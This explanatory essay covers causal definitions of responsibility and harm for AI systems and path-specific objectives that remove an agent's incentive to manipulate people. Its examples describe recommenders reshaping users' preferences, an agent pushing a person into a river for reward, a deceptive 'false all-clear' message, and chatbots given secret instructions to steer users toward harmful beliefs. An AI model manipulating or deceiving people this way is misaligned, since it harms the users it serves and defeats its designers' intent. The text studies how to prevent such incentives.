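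The active-route test can also fail when an AI acts through two people. Suppose an AI raises an alarm and two engineers each respond by shutting down the same server, though either could have done it alone. Without the alarm, the server would have stayed on. But if we hold one engineer's shutdown fixed and test the route through the other, the server shuts down with or without the alarm. Neither route is active, although the alarm clearly caused the shutdown. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses an example with this structure against Hitchcock's test.

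### Either would have been enough

The Halpern–Pearl definition lets the analyst freeze any set of variables, including none. In Halpern's modified version, an act is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, with those variables frozen at their actual values, changing the act prevents the outcome.
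3. The act has no superfluous parts. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause.

The alarm is now a cause of the shutdown, because with nothing frozen the server stays on without it.

In the overdetermined case, removing the AI's command makes no difference, whatever the analyst freezes, because the person also sent one. Removing both commands keeps the server on, so the definition counts the two together as a cause and each as part of a cause. This improves on the row of zeros, which would be the same if the AI's command had gone to a disconnected machine. In that case the AI's command would be superfluous and wouldn't be part of any cause.

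Earlier versions of the definition let analysts give the other variables values they did not actually have, within limits. Analysts could suppose that the person sent no command, and the AI's command then counted as a cause in its own right. Halpern sees some merit in both verdicts, but notes that the modified version distinguishes cases where either act is enough from cases where both are necessary.

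The modified version is still in use, for example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which also lists later refinements. One of these, by Beckers, defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Under this definition, each command would again be a cause, since each was sufficient by itself.

Halpern shows that whether someone counts as a cause can depend sharply on quantities. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 is enough, only the two together count as a cause. If it takes 80, the first company is a cause and the second is not even part of one, although Halpern notes that the law would typically count it as a cause. Halpern suggests handling this with degrees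 of blame that reflect what each polluter knew about the other.

The choice of variables also matters. Suppose the server executes the first command it receives and ignores the second, and the AI's arrived first. The analyst can turn this from an overdetermined case into a backup case by adding a variable for whether each command was executed. If the analyst freezes "the person's command was not executed", removing the AI's command keeps the server on, so the AI's command becomes a cause of the shutdown. The person's command is neither a cause nor part of one.

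Halpern defends this kind of sensitivity, arguing that including a variable for the mechanism shows that the analyst cares about the mechanism. Some theorists would rather avoid this sensitivity. Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process* develops a theory whose causal claims still hold when any further variables are added.

### Neither was enough alone

The joint case works like the drug that needs the protein it activates. Both natural effects are 0, and the total effect of 1 comes entirely from interaction. The two necessary effects are both 1, because undoing either act stops the payment. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, both acts are causes.

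Here the split shows that the AI could not have made the payment without the person's help, which the total effect does not show. But it doesn't divide the total effect into shares, because the natural effects add up to 0 and the necessary effects to 2, and neither sum matches the total. The pattern reverses with the two engineers, where the natural effect through each is 1 and the necessary effect through each is 0. The law on intervening acts determines whether a person's free decision to approve a payment relieves the AI's operator of liability.

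### Imagining a different past

The counterfactuals discussed so far change the AI's action and hold the background conditions fixed. Backtracking counterfactuals keep all the equations and instead change the background conditions, which then explain why the AI would have acted differently. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) sets out a version for structural causal models and applies it to explaining the outputs of AI systems.

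Suppose the AI and the person both sent shutdown commands because the server was overheating. In an ordinary counterfactual, we remove the AI's command but the server still overheats, so the person shuts it down. In a backtracking counterfactual, we can infer that if the AI had sent no command, the server would not have been overheating, so the person would not have sent one either and the server would have stayed on. The difference in outcome is then 1 instead of 0, but it comes from the overheating, not from anything the AI did.

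This makes backtracking a poor way to assign responsibility. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example in which two children throw stones at a bottle, and one stone smashes it before the other arrives. If the nearest alternative to the late throw is that neither child throws, the late throw counts as a cause of the smashing.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin mention backtracking in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* but neither define nor use it. Their method compares the decision a human–AI team made with the one a human alone would have made. They call an error "avoidable" if the human alone would have got the case right, and "inevitable" otherwise.

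A test of this on chest X-rays used a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one as a stand-in for the doctor. The AI decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to the stand-in. The two made 158 errors together, of which 73 were avoidable. Of the other 85, the AI had passed 2 to the stand-in and decided 83 by itself. Those 83 resemble the backup case: the total effect of deciding without the doctor was zero in each, because the stand-in would have made the same mistake.

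Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI and the designers of its referral rule responsible for the 83, because a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. That standard of conduct is defensible, but comparing outcomes could not establish it. The scheme also has a gap when the AI refers a case with a misleading reading and a doctor who would have been right alone believes that reading. Such an error counts as avoidable, so under the scheme's rules the AI is responsible for deciding and its designers for a poor referral rule, although the AI referred the case and the doctor made the decision.

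### From causing to harming

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. With $U$ for the utility of the person affected, the harm is the average of

$$\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}})$$

over the possibilities consistent with what happened. They illustrate it with two treatments for a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Both raise recovery to 80%. The first either cures patients or does nothing, so it harms nobody. The second kills the 20% who are allergic to it. If allergy is unrelated to the chance of natural recovery, half of these would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.1. A trial that recorded only recovery rates could not tell the treatments apart.

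A path-specific measure of harm covers cases where someone else would have caused the same harm anyway. It lets the default action take effect only along chosen paths and keeps everything else as it actually was. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm is 0, because Bob would have lost the clubs even if Alice had done nothing. The direct harm is 1, because it is calculated with Eve still doing nothing, as she actually did, and Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't taken them.

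This is the same comparison as in the necessary direct effect, and it has the same limitation. It gives the full loss when a colleague reimburses Bob, but no harm when a colleague restores the deleted file. Along the path through the colleague, the formula even assigns the AI a benefit of 1, because the deletion led the colleague to restore the file.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) builds on the Halpern–Pearl definition instead. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome that has lower utility than both a default level and some alternative outcome. The harm is *strict* if the alternative act would not have left the person even worse off.

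Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. A driver has 10 seconds to respond to an alert, but the crash is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, the driver. If we hold fixed that the two cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered away, so steering harmed him. It was not strict harm if the only alternative was to do nothing, because the collision would have injured him more. Bob replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as an option, and Bob is right about how he would have responded, the harm is strict.

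Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths lets an analyst tailor the result, and call for a principled way to choose them. Richens and colleagues answer that the paths and the default are part of the question, as they are for any path-specific effect. They also offer a counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' definition. An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. Holding the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed makes the officer a cause of the death, so the definition counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, although the officer could not have saved him.

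They also point out that if Bob gets his stolen money back, he is no worse off than under a natural default, so the theft counts as harmless. The same goes for the restored file.

### Identical equations

Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. The person survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause of survival under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. That seems wrong, since the assassin would not have added poison without the antidote.

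Yet this case has the same equations as the backup case. Let $a$ be the antidote and let $h=1$ if the assassin holds back. Then $h=1-a$, the victim survives if $\max(a,h)=1$, and all five effects match the backup row. Most people would still say that the AI's message is why the order went out, and that the antidote is not why the victim lived. Halpern separates such cases by asking how normal the imagined situation is, and poison without an antidote contradicts the assassin story. But a situation in which neither the AI nor the person sends the order also contradicts the backup story, so the analyst has to add a view of what is normal that is not in the equations.

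Richens and colleagues compare two stories with higher stakes. In one, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing \$2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob, which stops Eve from torturing him to death. Both stories have the same equations, with a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of 0. They use the direct harm to condemn the theft and the total harm to excuse the shooting, because Alice's only purpose in shooting Bob was to spare him from Eve.

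The path-specific split is therefore most useful for cases of cancelling, backup and joint action, as long as the analyst reports both the natural and the necessary effects. It can't be used to detect the AI's part in an overdetermined outcome, and the Halpern–Pearl definition is better for that. In the cases of the thief and the shooter, the split gives two answers, and choosing between them is a moral judgment.

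## Training an agent to ignore gains made through people

Designers can also use path-specific counterfactuals before an AI acts, by training it on a score that excludes any gains it makes through people. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this kind of score, called the path-specific objective, in 2022 and showed that several earlier proposals were special cases of it.

A recommender rewarded for each click, for example, can increase its reward by making users more predictable as well as by showing them better posts. Its designers could add a reward for good preferences, but someone would have to define which preferences are good.

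### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world's state *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples. They call the rest *robust*. Bandwidth use is robust because a video platform knows what bandwidth costs and can subtract that cost from the agent's reward.

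A state can be subtle for five reasons:

- *Not ordered:* there may be no correct ranking of political views, or it may be wrong to build one into a product.
- *Vague:* a ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to describe it reliably.
- *Unenforceable:* an agent that can rewrite its own reward program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- *Illegal:* a trading firm may know exactly what price it would like, but rewarding an agent for moving the market there could be market manipulation.
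- *Structural:* designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law as it stands and set aside the political consequences.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not remove the agent's incentive to change it. A reward for clicks does not include users' preferences, but those preferences affect clicks, so the agent can still increase its reward by changing them.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

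Researchers look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, still used in work such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it is trained to maximise. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. Every variable except the decisions has an equation. Adding a policy, a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes, turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model.

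Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Write $U$ for utility, $o$ for what the agent observes and $X_d$ for the value that a variable $X$ would take under some alternative decision $d$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a $d$ such that

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

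In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through $X$, and the second affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy would change the agent's utility. That change in utility is a natural indirect effect through $X$, with the optimal decision as the reference action.

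Suppose the trading agent from the original three-arrow example has bet on a crash, so its utility is 1 if the price crashes and 0 otherwise. Placing the order is optimal and gives an expected utility of 0.60. If the order stayed in the market but the traders behaved as if no order had been placed, expected utility would be 0.35. These values differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the traders' response.

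A graph can show where such incentives are possible even when nobody knows the probabilities. Everitt and colleagues prove that an instrumental control incentive on a variable is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect who falls ill, so the lecturer has no instrumental control incentive on illness.

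Under an older definition, an agent has an incentive to control anything it would benefit from controlling, whether or not it can. A chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

The recommender fails the test because a path runs from the posts it shows, through the user's opinions, to clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could gain by showing posts that stir up strong feelings. The graph can rule out an incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible, not whether this happens or how much the recommender would gain.

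### Building the objective

The path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate state had developed under a reference action. In the trading example, the delicate state is the traders' response and the reference action is placing no order. The agent therefore gets credit only for the natural direct effect of 0.16, rather than the total effect of 0.41.

Suppose the order also costs the agent a fee worth 0.2. An agent trained in the ordinary way places the order, because 0.41 is more than the fee. The path-specific agent doesn't, because 0.16 is less. If the fee falls to 0.1, both agents place the order. The chance of a crash then rises by the full 0.41 in both cases, because the traders still react even when the objective gives the agent no credit for their reaction.

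To write this generally, let $Z$ be the delicate variables, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ the reference action. The objective is, on average,

$$E[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}] - E[U_{\bar a}].$$

The second term is the same for every $a$, so it doesn't affect which action scores best. When there are several steps, $U$ is the total reward, and the calculation assumes the agent follows its expected policy at later steps.

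The objective blocks every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state. If it blocked only the arrows from the actions, the agent could still affect the delicate state through the robust state. For example, a recommender might influence someone's beliefs by first changing what their friends share. With both kinds of arrow blocked, no directed path runs from the action to the delicate state, so the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on it. The test applies to this altered graph because the path-specific objective rewards the agent for what would happen in the altered model.

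In practice, the method works like this:

1. Draw the causal graph and choose which variables are delicate.
2. Choose a reference action or policy.
3. Starting from the present situation, simulate how the delicate variables would develop under that reference, and save their values.
4. Score each candidate action by simulating its effects with the saved values substituted for the delicate variables.
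5. Train the agent to choose the actions with the highest scores, and repeat the calculation from the new situation at each later decision.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, applies the idea to the recommender. The system earns a reward for the clicks a user would have given if they had previously seen only inert posts (ones that do not change preferences). It therefore still gains by showing people what they like, but not by changing their preferences.

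### Where the substituted values come from

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the substituted values:

- A *policy baseline* simulates how the delicate state would develop under a trusted reference policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* applies a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, which requires knowing how it tends to change.
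- A *fixed state* keeps the delicate state at its present value, which is reasonable if the designers can record that value and expect it to change little.

An invented example shows how the choice can matter. A recommender must decide whether to commission a football series or a cooking series and promote it for a month. The user currently clicks on 50% of football posts and 40% of cooking posts, but has just started cooking lessons. With a neutral mix of posts, the user would click on 50% of football posts and 60% of cooking posts in a month's time. Promoting football would raise the football figure to 80%, and promoting cooking would raise the cooking figure to 70%. If the system's reward is next month's click rate on the series it commissioned, the scores are:

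| How the recommender sets next month's interests | Football | Cooking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: the real effect of each choice | 0.80 | 0.70 | Football |
| Policy baseline: simulate a neutral mix of posts | 0.50 | 0.60 | Cooking |
| State baseline: assume interest in cooking grows by 0.05 a month | 0.50 | 0.45 | Football |
| Fixed state: use today's interests | 0.50 | 0.40 | Football |

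The state baseline and the fixed state both leave out the effect of the cooking lessons, so they lead to the same choice as ordinary training. Unlike ordinary training, they give the agent no credit for making the user keener on football. If promotion could raise that interest to 100%, football's ordinary score would rise to 1.00, while its other three scores would stay at 0.50.

An inaccurate baseline can therefore lead to poor recommendations without restoring the incentive to change the user. The incentive stays absent only if the substituted values do not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Substituting the values that the agent's own behavior would produce is the same as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues add that the values must not depend on the policy still being trained, because the usual guarantees that training will settle on a good policy would not apply.

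### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method in a small simulated world, where an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route always works, but the ice cream melts on the way and is worth little. A person is blocking the short route, which runs beside a river, and the agent can push them in. The rewards are:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
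|---|---|---|
| Long route | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
| Short route | Nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
| Push | 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into the river, takes the short route and earns 10. The path-specific agent's objective treats the person's position as the delicate state and holds it fixed. While the person is on the path, the objective scores every plan as if they will stay there. The short route is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

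The researchers also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time and could therefore push the person by accident. To compare the agents, they used a corrected score that subtracts 11 for pushing, which none of the agents saw in training:

| Agent | Behavior | Average reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short route | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long route | 1 | 1 |
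| Path-specific, with random actions | Usually takes the long route, but adapts after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

After an accidental push, the agent makes its next decision with the person already in the river. The fixed state is now "in the river", so the agent takes the short route and earns 10, taking advantage of a change it had no incentive to cause.

Dividing the 0.53 gap between 1.43 and 0.9 by the penalty of 11 implies that the agent pushed the person in about 5% of runs. If it had taken the long route even after an accident, its corrected score would have been about 0.47, so adapting recovered most of the score lost to accidents.

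In this world, any penalty above 9 would have stopped the ordinary agent from pushing, so a path-specific objective wasn't necessary. Farquhar and colleagues chose a simple case to show how the method works, but they intend it for states such as political beliefs, where nobody can say what the penalty should be. They also tested the method on a simulated recommender, where removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it.

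### No incentive, no influence and no change

The path-specific agent has no reason to push the person, but its objective doesn't penalize pushing either. Pushing the person and then taking the long route also scores 1 under the rewards in the table. If the agent valued later rewards slightly less, going straight to the long route would be the better choice. But the agent would push if doing so also brought it some small benefit that didn't depend on where the person ended up.

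A designer who wants the agent to avoid influencing people needs a different tool, such as an impact measure, which penalises the agent according to how far the delicate state ends up from where it would have been under a reference action. With a large enough penalty, the agent wouldn't influence the person for a small benefit. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, distinguish an agent that tries not to influence people, as this one does, from an agent that is simply not trying to influence them.

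However, the penalty puts the delicate state back on a path from the agent's decision to its score, which gives the agent a new instrumental control incentive. Ward and colleagues warn that a recommender with such a penalty might try to stop users from developing new interests, because these interests could move their preferences away from the baseline.

Keeping people unchanged is yet another aim. Suppose the person on the path decides to go for a swim. An agent penalized only for its own influence can leave them alone, because they would have gone swimming anyway. An agent penalized for any change in the person's position would have a reason to stop them. The path-specific agent has no reason to stop them, and would take the short route once the person had left.

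The appropriate aim depends on the problem. Carey suggests a path-specific objective when the concern is that a recommender will deliberately alter people's preferences, because this objective still lets users discover new interests. If political activists are using the platform to radicalise people, designers may want the recommender to suppress the activists' material. An impact measure would suit this better, because it gives the agent an incentive to keep users' views near the baseline.

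The path-specific objective also removes incentives to change the delicate state in ways that help people. Suppose the designers of the ice cream agent added a reward for getting the person out of the river. Because the objective holds the delicate state fixed, it would score every plan as if the person stayed in the water, so a rescue would add no reward. Similarly, if a tutoring program's designers treated all of a student's beliefs as delicate, the program would have no incentive to correct a mistaken one.

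### How much the diagram can show

Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent without an instrumental control incentive can be interpreted as not intending to affect the delicate state. Carey distinguishes intention from incentive, because intention depends on the agent's beliefs while the incentive depends on how the world works. An agent with false beliefs could therefore intend to influence someone even if it had nothing to gain.

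The result can also depend on how the diagram describes the agent, even when the agent's behaviour is the same. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a program trained by Q-learning. The program learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows the program maximising reward, the state of the world after its action lies on a path from its decision to its utility, so it can have an incentive to control that state. If the diagram instead shows it maximising the estimate, there is no such path and the incentive disappears.

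An auditor should therefore check whether the program learned its estimates from ordinary rewards or from path-specific scores. With ordinary rewards, an action that raises reward by manipulating people will have a high estimate, even though the second diagram shows no incentive. Path-specific scores should keep gains made through people out of the estimates.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes these diagrams more broadly for treating one agent as acting in an otherwise random world. People and other programs can change their behavior once they learn how an agent decides. Video makers, for example, may make different videos once they work out what a recommender favors. Carey notes that when others respond strategically to an agent's policy, influence can travel by routes that the original graph does not show. Researchers have developed diagrams with several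 agents, but Carey left a full analysis of incentives in them to future work.

### What designers need

The method requires a causal graph, a simulator, a way to measure the delicate state, and an ethical decision about what counts as delicate.

Designers know what the agent can observe and what they reward it for, so those parts of the graph are easier to draw than the arrows between people. If designers treat the mood of a group chat as robust when it is part of what its members believe, the agent keeps its incentive to manipulate that mood. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw a causal influence diagram of their task and revise it as they work. This could save designers some effort, but the agent's mistakes would then affect which of its gains count as coming through people.

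The simulator is necessary because experiments alone cannot determine the scores over several steps. Given a simulator, substituting the values takes little extra computation, and it added less than 15% to training time in the simulated recommender.

Replacing the simulator with predictions from real data can bring the incentive back unnoticed. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender rewarded for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. They warn that if this model includes the effects of opinions changed by earlier posts, a post could score well because other posts have changed people's minds. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it by itself.

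Beliefs and preferences are also hard to measure. The agent doesn't need to observe them, but whoever calculates its score does. More clicks on political videos could mean a user's views have changed or the videos have improved. Carey cites work in which Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from gradual shifts in a user's behavior, under additional assumptions about how preferences change. Ward and colleagues note that this work used a toy environment and that researchers still need to extend it to real systems.

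## Influence and harm that remain after the incentive is removed

A path-specific objective changes how designers score an agent's actions, but it doesn't change the actions' effects. In the trading example, the agent's order still made human traders sell.

Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover effects of this kind. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy can move that variable more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy, whether or not the agent gains from the difference. For example, a recommender may change opinions because the most persuasive videos are also the ones users already wanted to click on. An impact incentive is possible whenever the variable and the agent's utility are both downstream of the agent's decision. Since any useful agent can affect its own utility, the graph can rule out an impact incentive only on variables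 the agent cannot affect.

### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues looked for leftover influence in a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Twenty small neural networks, each with its own users, learn to predict which articles people will click on. A user type that clicks visits more often afterward, and every user type grows more interested in whatever it sees. Every 10 steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. This copying favors networks whose users have become easier to predict, so it creates an incentive to change users' tastes.

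The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, since a good service may fairly try to win loyal users. They changed only the score used to decide which networks to copy, and left the networks' ordinary learning alone. One version calculated this score from users' starting preferences. Another used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's preference for their favorite topic grew slightly at every step.

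Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as fast as before, so the method did not disrupt the permitted path.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each network to a different group of users at every step, so that it rarely benefits from the changes it has caused. This weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because networks eventually return to groups they have already influenced. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, swapping slowed learning at first, and preferences drifted less. But the variety of users later made the networks more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, and in this simulation that repetition changes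 their tastes.

Even random recommendations caused some drift. The designers had assumed that people come to like what they see, so this result is weak evidence about real users. But it does show that an agent can change people without an incentive to do so, or even a goal.

### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if an agent that is not trying to influence it is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling or even being used as a mallet. Path-specific objectives are safe only when the delicate state is stable.

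One example of ordinary behavior harming a state is enough to show that the state is unstable, but it is much harder to show that a state is stable. Deliberate action can harm any manipulable state, and an agent might happen to take the same actions while pursuing something else. A state can therefore be stable only with respect to some range of behavior, and designers rarely know in advance everything an agent will do. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

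Tests can put an upper limit on the risk but can't rule it out. If a company tries a chatbot on 1,000 people and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million users would be harmed. The next version of the chatbot would also need a new test.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influence from many directions and can think critically about it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot changed people's beliefs about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each discussed one such question with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some chatbots had secret instructions to steer the user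 toward something harmful, such as dependence on AI, or toward something beneficial. Others had no hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Ratings moved by an average of 15.8 points in one direction or the other, though the median shift was near zero. A harmful hidden aim doubled the odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief. If 20% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the figure to 33%.

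This is good evidence that such beliefs can be manipulated, but testing their stability also requires knowing how the chatbots without a hidden aim affected them. The 15.8-point figure covers every group, and everyone had a conversation, so it may include changes that came simply from rating the same statement twice. Comparison with a group that gave both ratings without talking to a chatbot would separate those changes from the effect of the conversation. The researchers took the second rating straight after the conversation, so it is unknown how long the changes lasted.

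Other studies that Shen and colleagues summarize give mixed evidence. Sabour and colleagues (2025) found that a hidden objective alone moved people toward harmful choices almost as effectively as one combined with explicit psychological tactics, which suggests that removing bad objectives would prevent much of the harm. Contro and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots often became manipulative even under seemingly harmless instructions, although language models generated the conversations in that study. Hewitt and colleagues found that chatbots moved political opinions in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls, in which citizens hear balanced information and discuss it. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking to an AI could durably weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 that language models could also persuade people to believe them. Beliefs that a conversation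 can move in either direction may be less stable than Farquhar and colleagues hoped.

### When the reward and the harm go together

In an early version of their work on incentives, Carey and colleagues warned that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable can act as a proxy for it. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) developed this warning into an objection.

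In a mobile game, for example, an algorithm can sell an expensive weapon by matching a new player with a far better opponent who carries it. The player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive, designers could reward the algorithm for the purchases it predicts the player would have made if their original opinion of each weapon had not changed.

Suppose the game has a longsword and a costlier mace that is equally good, and new players know this. Losing to an opponent with the mace makes a player overrate it, but the player also starts to learn how to use a mace. The algorithm's data contain only the first two of these rows:

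| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player picks up | Player's opinion | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Weapons equally good | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Weapons equally good | Never observed |

The new reward depends on the third row. If the algorithm has learned that opinions drive purchases, it will predict a longsword there and get no extra reward for showing off the mace. If it has learned that skill drives purchases, it will predict a mace and keep manipulating players. Both rules fit the data perfectly. With millions of players, the third row might occasionally occur, but only for unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of every player on this one customer.

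A correct causal model would fill in the missing row but not remove every form of the problem. Koen Holtman, who works on related agent designs, gives an example in a comment on the post. A site suggests five articles in turn, and readers leave if they don't click. They click on a cat article with probability 0.5 and on a first panda article with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads about pandas becomes obsessed and clicks on every panda article after that. Five panda articles bring 2.0 clicks on average and five cat articles bring 0.97, so an ordinary click-maximizer shows pandas and makes readers obsessed with them. An agent that scores each series by readers' original interests values the panda series at 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

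Now suppose readers start out liking pandas a little more and click on a first panda article with probability 0.6. The panda series is then worth 1.38 clicks by their original interests, so the agent without the incentive also shows pandas, and its readers become just as obsessed as the manipulator's. This happens because the articles that appeal to readers' original interests are also the ones that change those interests. Farquhar and colleagues raise a more serious case, in which the content that best fits a user's present worldview would also radicalize them.

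In a reply to the post, Everitt agreed that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. He and his co-authors had renamed their concept an *instrumental* control incentive to make the distinction clear. The response to Everitt was that the danger goes further, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were aiming at the variable, and the panda readers are affected the same way whether or not it is.

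### A careful message that loses twice

Removing an incentive can also remove a reason to take care. Suppose an AI manages repairs to a town's water pipes and sends residents a message about each repair. Its reward depends on repair speed, customer ratings and the cost of any disruption.

A careless message takes no time to write, so the repair adds 2, but the message causes a panic that subtracts 5. A careful message slows the repair slightly, so the repair adds 1, and the message alarms nobody. A manipulative message takes so long to write that the repair adds nothing, but the message convinces residents that the service is superb, and their ratings add 6.

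| Message | Repair | Through residents' beliefs | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2 | −5 | −3 | 2 |
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

An AI trained in the ordinary way sends the manipulative message. The path-specific objective excludes all effects that run through residents' beliefs, so an AI trained on it sends the careless message, and the town panics. If no manipulative message were available, the ordinarily trained AI would send the careful message, but the AI trained on the path-specific objective would still send the careless one, so the safety measure would cause the panic.

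### Counting some effects through people

The designers could block the path through customer ratings and leave the path through panic open. The careless message would then score −3, the careful one 1 and the manipulative one 0, so the careful message would win.

However, the open path restores the AI's incentive to control whether people panic, even by deceiving them. Suppose the AI could also send a false all-clear, which is as quick to write as the careless message and keeps everyone calm. The false all-clear would score 2, which is higher than the careful message's score.

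The two paths may also be hard to separate. If ratings and panic both depend on whether residents think the water is safe, that belief is a recanting witness, and the score depends on assumptions that no experiment can test.

In comments, Holtman considers blocking more paths instead. In the weapons example, designers could treat the player's skill as delicate, along with the player's opinions. Each variable they add weakens the algorithm's ability to increase sales by any route. Holtman notes that if they added enough variables, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

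### Penalizing predicted shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed predicting, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change users' preferences, and training it to avoid large changes. Their method uses records of what users saw and chose to infer their preferences and simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender.

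Since nobody can list all the bad changes in users' preferences, the researchers list a few *safe shifts* and penalize departures from them. One is no change. Another is the change that would happen under random recommendations, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The training score adds up the value that users' real preferences, their starting preferences and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations each assign to the items they pick.

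Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices are more predictable in some regions of preference than in others. The last three columns show the three parts of the score:

| Recommender | Sum | Real preferences | Starting preferences | Under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next click | 9.69 | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 6.33 | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
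| Long-term, with penalty | 16.05 | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender drove users into one predictable region, where they picked items they would not have valued at all earlier. The penalty kept users much closer to the safe shifts. The penalized recommender's higher sum is expected, because it was trained to maximize that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%.

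The first row also bears on path-specific objectives. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to shape later preferences, yet it shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the long-term recommender, though by less. Carroll and colleagues cite this as an argument against any approach that only stops a recommender from planning to influence people.

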